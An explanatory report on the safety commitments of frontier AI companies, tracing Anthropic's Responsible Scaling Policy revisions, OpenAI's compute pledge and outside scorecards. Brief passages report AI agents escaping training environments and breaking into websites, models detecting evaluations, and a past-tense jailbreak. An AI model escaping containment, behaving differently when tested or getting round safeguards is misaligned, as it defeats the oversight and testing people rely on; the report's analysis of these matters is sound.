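# The contested safety and governance records of leading AI companies, and how far their employees' judgements can be trusted

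## What AI companies have promised, and why outsiders find it hard to check

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France build similar models. Since 2023, most of these companies have made public promises about how they will keep their models from doing serious harm. Researchers, officials and the companies' own staff disagree about how far to trust those promises.

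The question matters even to people who have never used an AI product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so developers have less reason to spend money on preventing them. For example, a woman whose face someone puts into a fake sexual image may not be a customer of the company whose model made it, so she can't respond by taking her business elsewhere. ABC News reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that AI agents, programs that act on a computer with some independence, got out of the closed environments in which leading companies were training them and broke into outside websites that year. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that AI much smarter than people could lead to "the disempowerment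 of humanity or even human extinction", so a company that takes this risk exposes everyone to it.

### The main types of promise

A safety framework is a company's published policy naming dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI, for example, says it will not release a model that could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework. Nine set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve also left themselves a way to revise the policy. Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the change a walk-back of its pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required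 safeguards are not ready.

A system card (some companies say "model card") is the safety report a company publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and their results. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation, such as METR, that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims. The company writes the system card itself and usually decides how much the evaluator gets to see.

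Companies have also made joint pledges to governments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments covered matters such as adversarial testing, public reporting and the protection of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The pledges from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 were milder. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described commitments on sharing usage data and serving neglected languages, with no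 overt mention of coordinating against risk.

Some promises concern who holds power inside the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects part of its board. Other promises concern money, staff and computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Several companies also used to forbid military uses of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

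AI companies continue to make new promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026.

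Most of these commitments are voluntary, although the law has begun to require some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but they still choose most of its contents.

### Four questions about trustworthiness

"Can we trust this company?" is really four questions, and people often offer evidence on one as if it settled another.

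A company's leaders may issue warnings because they believe them, or because warnings go down well with regulators and the public. When the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing in September 2026, experts and former government evaluators told ABC News that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, with stock market listings in prospect. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The two motives are compatible, since a sincere company can also benefit from being seen as sincere.

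Even a company that intends to keep its safety promises may not be competent to do so. It could follow its own procedure exactly and still release something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that pre-release tests often fail to predict what happens afterwards. In one case, researchers got past a model's safeguards by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

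AI companies' promises may be hard to enforce. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary commitments carry no penalties and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the ones made in 2023. Promises may be hard to enforce inside a company too, because a safety committee may not have the power to stop a launch that the chief executive wants.

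A company may not keep its promises under greater commercial pressure. If it delays a model for more testing, it may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the sums at stake are growing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a company sells shares to the public, is dated October 26, 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines the filing closely and takes it to mean that the company will bring in the embedded evaluators by itself but will slow down development only if the rest of the industry does too.

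A company can be sincere about a safety promise but not competent enough to keep it. In a hypothetical case, a company promises never to release a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and its founders would rather close the business than break that promise. Its testers question the model in a plain chat window, where it does badly. After the release, customers connect the same model to search tools and laboratory software, and it does well. An employee could truthfully vouch for the founders' honesty, but that would not make anyone safer.

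If a regulator could reliably stop a dangerous release, it would matter much less whether the chief executive was sincere. Where no one outside the company has that power, much depends on the character of a few people and how they handle pressure. This is one reason their colleagues' opinions of them attract so much attention.

### Why the evidence is hard to get

Outsiders can check some promises using public documents. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's December 2025 list of companies with such frameworks includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six missing from it are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

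Most promises are harder to check because only the companies have the facts needed to check them. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how a model did on private tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this is never disclosed. The companies also have in-house models that are more capable than any they sell. Outside scientists cannot simply repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will cost more than a billion by 2027 if the trend continues. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, such as protecting a model from theft. The Seoul text allows for this by excusing companies from disclosures that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, though in practice the company is the first to judge what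 is proportionate.

When a company publishes nothing about a commitment, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept it. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public document from the company, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company with excellent security that it chose not to describe would get the same score as a company with poor security.

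About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never delivered the 20% of computing power it had promised. No system card or policy document would have revealed this; it came out because insiders spoke anonymously. The wording of the promise would also have made it hard to audit. According to one person quoted by Quartz, OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year.

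The worst outcomes from AI have not happened, but this is weak evidence that any particular company is careful. Airlines' safety records are informative because airlines fly constantly, so a careless one soon shows up in the accident figures. Catastrophes from AI, if they come, may be rare and very large. Suppose a careful company has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a careless company has a one in a hundred chance. The careful company would then have about a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the careless one about a 90% chance. Ten years without a disaster would therefore tell an observer little about which kind of company it was, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Observers have to look instead at smaller events, such as near misses, skipped tests and warnings that managers overruled, which outsiders tend not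 to hear about.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 letter from thirteen current and former staff of frontier AI developers, argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements keep them from doing so. Employees are also often paid partly in shares, so those who offer reassurance about their company have a financial interest in being believed. Those who criticise it may have a grievance or work for a rival. These motives don't make their testimony false, but they are reasons to check whether other evidence supports it.

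### Record and trajectory

A company's record is what it has done so far, including the promises it kept or broke, the tests it ran and the releases it held back. Its trajectory is how it is likely to behave as its models grow more capable and the pressures on it increase. Documents and witnesses can in principle settle a dispute about the record, but a claim about trajectory is a forecast, and anyone making it has to explain why the future should or should not resemble the past.

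The military promises show that an accurate account of a company's current policies can be a poor guide to its future ones. In 2023, the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not allow military use. A prediction that this would still be true in 2026 would have been wrong for all four. Predictions can also be too pessimistic, since a company may learn from an embarrassment, or a new law may compel it to do what it would not do by choice.

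A company's record is the best starting point for predicting its behaviour, but its value as evidence depends on the conditions the company faced at the time. If a small laboratory held back a model when it had few customers, that is some evidence of its intentions, but it doesn't show what the laboratory would do with public shareholders, enormous bills for computing power and a rival a few weeks behind. Arguments about AI companies often go wrong because one side defends what a company has done while the other criticises where it is heading, and both may be right.

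### The kinds of evidence

Written promises are the easiest evidence to obtain. Comparing successive versions of a safety framework shows what a company committed to and what it later withdrew, but not what staff did when a test went badly. Outside audits, scorecards and reviews come closer to showing that. They are particularly useful for judging competence, but they are only as good as the access reviewers are given. Charters, securities filings and court records are better sources on who can make a company act. They have an advantage over a blog post because people can face legal penalties for lying in a filing or under oath.

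A company's actions when safety was expensive are better evidence of its sincerity and staying power. A delayed launch or a refused contract can be a costly signal, an act that is informative because an insincere company would be unlikely to bear the cost. But the cost is hard to work out, because caution can also be good publicity, and a company may present something it would have done anyway as a sacrifice.

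Employees can provide information that documents leave out. Some speak out when they resign, as the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 by calling for a pause in AI development. How many others do so depends on their contracts, their fear of dismissal and their legal protection. A non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company, can make a worried workforce look contented. Open letters, surveys and retention figures also provide evidence about those who stay. But a safety researcher may stay because they trust the company, want the shares or believe the work would go worse if others did it, and a retention figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Deciding how much weight to give an employee's view of the company's trajectory therefore requires a separate examination of the reasons people give for staying and leaving.

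## Written safety promises and how they were revised

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The company keeps the old versions online, so anyone can see what it promised, what it withdrew and when. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment many of its supporters had valued most, and people who have read the same documents still disagree about whether it broke its word.

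### The 2023 commitment to pause

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2, which meant that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what someone could find with a search engine. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic listed the security it would need before training a level 3 model and the further safeguards it would need before releasing one.

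Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow those procedures. Staff would test for signs of the next level every time effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, grew fourfold. They would design the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had either shown that the warning was false or put the safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to stop.

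The text left little room for excuses based on what rivals were doing. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own acceptable. It could imagine substantially loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, said that the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

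When Anthropic announced the policy, it also called the commitments "our current best guess" and warned that course corrections would almost certainly be necessary. The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small, such as defining a new level or adjusting a test.

### How the text changed

Within a year Anthropic had found its own rules hard to follow. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility. Version 2.0, of October 2024, allowed six months between some tests where the first version had allowed three, and it dropped the fixed safety margin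 but kept the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month let the company fill gaps with interim measures, but if a model's required security was not ready, the company would not train further models as capable as that one. If interim measures failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.

Version 2, from 2024, also let Anthropic loosen its rules in more situations. In 2023 only something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe would have justified doing so. Under version 2, if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for itself, on the ground that it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

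| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures; pause training if security falls short | No general duty to pause; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If rivals lack safeguards | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the risk | Treats the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |
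| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Define level 4 before training a level 3 model | No duty to define the next level in advance, from March 2025 | Recommends a strong argument for safety, with no fixed list of controls |
| What Anthropic publishes | Test results, where possible | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separated the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic had left its existing protections in place but weakened its promises about future ones. For example, Anthropic had planned to secure sufficiently dangerous models against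 theft by state-backed hackers, but that standard is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would make a full case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

Anthropic kept much of its enforcement system. A Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees the policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its procedures. Anthropic also retained its promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

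In place of the pause, Anthropic (2026) offered more information about what it was doing. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an in-house system that found jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for the company's rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That month's roadmap also included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

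The new Risk Reports cover Anthropic's public models and any in-house model that poses significantly greater risks. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must obtain an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

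Anthropic has sought some reviews before it was required to. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the company's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. A reviewer who can publish such criticism is a real check on the company's claims, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead and do not have to wait for the review.

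Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither promise covers a close race in which some rivals are careless or Anthropic cannot tell how careful they are, which is when a company would feel most pressure to cut corners.

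Anthropic has revised version 3 four times, sometimes tightening it and sometimes loosening it. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group of employees who see complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of the material. It also decided that AI would not cross the threshold for automated research if it sped up the work enormously but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Both promises to delay depend on this definition, as does any outside review that the policy requires without a request from the Trust.

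### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument rests on the claim that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while its competitors carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence what happens next. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The US government was showing more interest in competitiveness than in safety rules. If all of this is right, a company that kept the 2023 promise might stop for years without making the world safer.

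It is hard to dispute that the risk depends on every developer. How much a company would lose by pausing alone is less certain, because that depends on how far behind the others are and how they would react. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argued instead that in the current political climate the company would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. There was little evidence for either prediction, since no leading developer had tried a long pause on its own.

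The argument also depends on Anthropic remaining more careful than the companies it was trying to keep up with. Being careful means acting carefully, so if Anthropic matches the speed of its least careful rival, it gives up part of what made its presence among the leading developers valuable. Any other developer could make the same argument about itself.

Anthropic and Karnofsky also argued that the old thresholds encouraged self-deception. Anthropic might have to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed one, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model had not, and the tests were vague enough to allow this. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude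 Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing a junior researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended more on subjective judgement than it would like.

This is good evidence that the old policy distorted the company's judgement, but Anthropic could have addressed that without dropping the consequence, by letting an outsider decide when a model had crossed a threshold. In response to a similar demand, for more outside review, it said that no well-established organisations existed to do such work. Without the threat of having to stop, staff also have less reason to get safeguards ready in time. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

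Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a family stake in the company's success. He said he had never meant the policies to cause a long voluntary pause, and had hoped they would push companies to build safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to copy and help people agree about the risks.

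In Karnofsky's experience, the policy worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable target. Defending models against jailbreaks needed help from many busy departments, and he believed Anthropic would not have managed it as well without a written policy. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models requiring security against state-backed thieves would arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either.

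Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but then warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its roadmap.

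### Whether the policy was ever a promise

Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy. Karnofsky also said that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The versions from October 2024 onwards do include this warning, but the 2023 version allowed for this only in an extreme emergency. He accepted that readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

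A promise that can be amended is still binding until it is changed. A lease that lets the landlord raise the rent with notice still fixes this month's rent, though not the rent in three years' time. Similarly, Anthropic had promised to follow whichever version of its policy was in force and to change it only through the board. People who expected the pause commitment to last for ever had read too much into the document. But if Anthropic's staff had told them it was permanent, they would have a fair complaint, whatever the document said.

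Some Anthropic employees seem to have told outsiders that the policy was binding. One long-standing critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees told him that it tied the company to the mast, and that he should hold the company to its word. An Anthropic researcher had publicly defended the policy by saying that it made very clear under what conditions the company would pause. After the change, he said he had meant only that the lines were clear, and had never claimed that Anthropic would not move them. The recalled conversations are weaker evidence than a published text, since memories shift and critics have reasons to recall the most damaging version. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such accounts but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had acted on it. Still, the accounts fit what Anthropic wrote in 2023, that it expected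 the rules to be "difficult, binding constraints". Employees who repeated this may have been sincere, but they were wrong about what their employer would do.

Mowshowitz made the complaint most fully. He thought Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, which was much better than quietly breaking the rules before a release. He did not think the company should pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argued that people had relied on the commitment, and that a company that breaks its word for good reasons must still accept the consequences. He proposed that Anthropic stop calling its plans commitments and describe them as intentions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his detailed reading of the new text, he still welcomed the policy's recommendation that developers guard against misuse by insiders, including the chief executive.

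He also predicted that Anthropic would not pause for long if doing so would seriously hurt the company, and he promised to admit publicly if he was wrong. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model for six weeks to develop stronger protections. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This shows that the company can delay a release without a rule requiring it to, but six weeks is much shorter than the multi-year pause Karnofsky had in mind when he argued against an unconditional promise.

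### What other companies say about their rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its competitors. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed. It would also have to publicly announce the adjustment, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

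Google DeepMind's wording was shorter and gave the company more discretion. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta defined danger partly by comparison with other developers' models. Under the framework it published that same month, it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. The rule might therefore not apply if attackers could already get the same help from a competitor's model.

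Each of these clauses is reasonable for a company acting alone, because a safeguard on one model does little good if an attacker can use another that has none. But when all the companies have such clauses, one careless release can give every other company grounds to do less. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, since the company would have to stay ahead of the rival and tell the public what it was doing. Google DeepMind's wording had no such conditions. Anthropic's 2023 footnote had explicitly ruled out this reasoning to avoid a "race to the bottom", but version 2 introduced it.

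### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of its computing power on controlling AI much smarter than people, and announced a new research group, the Superalignment team, at the same time. The pledge was shorter than Anthropic's policy and had no amendment clause. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the company had fallen short of the pledge. The published text is strong evidence of what OpenAI promised, but the evidence that it fell short is weaker because Fortune's sources were anonymous, though several of them agreed.

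That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company answered that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole business, not just one team. The 2023 wording partly supports this answer, because it assigned the computing power to a research problem without reserving it for a particular team. But that problem was narrower than safety work across the whole business, which could include teaching ChatGPT to refuse offensive requests. On the company's reading, it could meet its target without doing much of the research it had announced.

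The pledge should also have become easier to keep over time. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company has bought far more since. If the total grew tenfold, for example, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. A shortage of computing power might explain a slow start, but it would be a poor excuse for never delivering. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how much computing power it had used to meet the pledge, and for what work.

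### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

There is much less evidence for another alleged promise. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risks, published a long critique arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He alleged, among other things, that Amodei had told people privately that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities, meaning it would not build models more capable than everyone else's. Mowshowitz recalled getting the same impression from several people, who expressed it with varying degrees of commitment. He said Anthropic must have known that supporters were basing career decisions on this, and that he had seen no sign of anyone correcting them.

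Some Anthropic employees have responded by denying that the company advanced the frontier, a claim that became harder to maintain as its models came to rank among the leading ones. Others have denied that the company ever promised not to advance it.

The published record contains no promise as plain as the one critics remember. In a March 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had held back the first Claude model in 2022 to use it for safety research. This shows an intention at the time and makes the critics' recollections more plausible. But six months later Anthropic gave readers fair warning when it wrote of more dangerous models that its goal was "not to prohibit development" but to make their use safe. It is quite possible that Amodei described an intention and his listeners heard a promise, or that he said different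 things to different people.

Samin also accused Anthropic of weakening the Responsible Scaling Policy without telling people, which readers can check against the texts. The promise to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could afford a pause is missing from the governance commitments in version 2.2. Anthropic rewrote those commitments in October 2024, but its long changelog entry for that month does not mention the removal. Anthropic should have explained it, because keeping such a promise is expensive for a growing company.

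He also complained about Anthropic's decision in May 2025 that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company first used level 3 safeguards that same month. This time it recorded the change and justified it by saying that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that a would-be attacker was more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak. That reasoning may be sound, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

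### Telling a justified revision from a broken promise

No company can write rules in 2023 that will suit every AI model of 2026, so a changed policy is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The important questions are how much notice the company gave, what reasons it offered, who approved the change and who had relied on the old text.

Notice of a change is useful only if people can respond before it takes effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force. In version 2.2 the company had promised to update the public text before any changes took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish changes on the day they take effect. In its favour, Anthropic changed the rules before it had declared that any model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so it did not do so to escape a pause already under way. OpenAI gave no notice of a change to its pledge, since it maintains that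 nothing changed.

A company's reasons for revising a promise are more convincing when they rest on something it could not have known when it made the promise. Anthropic learned a good deal after 2023 about how hard it is to test for dangerous abilities and to secure a model against state attackers. But it knew about competition from the start, and had written a footnote about rivals' behaviour. If it believed then that pausing alone would be harmful, it should have said so in the first version.

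Approval of a change is a stronger safeguard when the approver does not gain from a looser rule. Anthropic's procedure requires the board to approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not give the Trust a veto. In OpenAI's case, the public does not know who decided how much computing power the team would receive, or whether anyone outside management had a say.

Reliance is the hardest of the four to measure and the main reason people felt betrayed. Some say that employees joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment. Other people supported such policies instead of an immediate slowdown because they expected companies to stop if their models became too dangerous. A company that knows people relied on its commitment in these ways owes them more than a changelog entry when it revises that commitment.

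By these standards, Anthropic openly withdrew a real promise in version 3.0. It had serious reasons and proper approval, but it gave too little notice to those who had relied on the promise. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI handled its pledge worse, because it neither delivered the computing power nor announced a revision. The standards cannot settle the argument about the frontier, because the two sides disagree about whether there was a promise. A company that wanted people to rely on its next safety framework could commit to several months' notice before weakening it and give an independent body the power to block the change, neither of which Anthropic does in version 3.4.

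## Outside audits, scorecards and reviews

Outsiders have tried to find out whether AI companies do what they promised by scoring them on their public documents, sending them questionnaires and, in a few cases, reading their confidential reports. When assessors have less access, their results depend more on how much a company chooses to publish.

### Scores from public documents

In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the eight White House commitments, using only what the companies had published about themselves and excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced AI safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company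 got a point for each indicator if the documents gathered by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Apple was at a disadvantage because it signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to publish something, compared with seventeen for the first seven companies.

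The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Its three indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Wang and colleagues accept that the commitment suits some signatories badly, since several mostly don't develop models.

The researchers defended scoring silence as zero by arguing that the companies had made these commitments in public and had said they favoured transparency, and that most could disclose a little more without harming their security or business. The rule also gives every company control over its own score. Giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would have been worse, because a company could then have scored well by publishing nothing.

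But this makes the study a much better test of disclosure than of conduct. OpenAI came first on evidence that ran to the end of 2024, the year it dissolved the Superalignment team. The researchers had excluded press reports, so Fortune's report that the team never got its promised computing power could not count against the company. A yes-or-no indicator also gives a modest effort the same point as a large one. Because the researchers searched for anything companies had done since the start of 2023, a company could also score points for work it had begun before it promised anything.

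### Late and missing system cards

A simpler test, which needs no panel of experts, is to compare a model's release date with that of its system card. The White House commitments included publishing reports on the abilities, limitations and safety testing of new models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it the company's most intelligent model, and opened it to all users of its Gemini app within days. It published the model card on April 16, after journalists and policy researchers had complained. Google had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

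OpenAI has the better excuse. Wang and colleagues point out that the text both companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market. OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1, so on a strict reading it did not have to publish a card. Google can't easily use that defence for a model it had presented as its best. Calling the release experimental doesn't help much either, since the public could use the model.

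A three-week delay is a small failing, and a card published on time can still be useless. But publishing a document on launch day is much easier than holding back a model. If a company doesn't publish on time, the most likely explanation is that its safety paperwork cannot delay a launch, which matters because the company promises to delay launches for more serious reasons.

### The AI Safety Index

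The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, covers nine companies in the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute used public documents and, unlike Wang and colleagues, included news reports. It also surveyed the companies about matters they seldom disclose, such as protection for whistleblowers.

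Seven experts volunteered to review the evidence and grade each company in each domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
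| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

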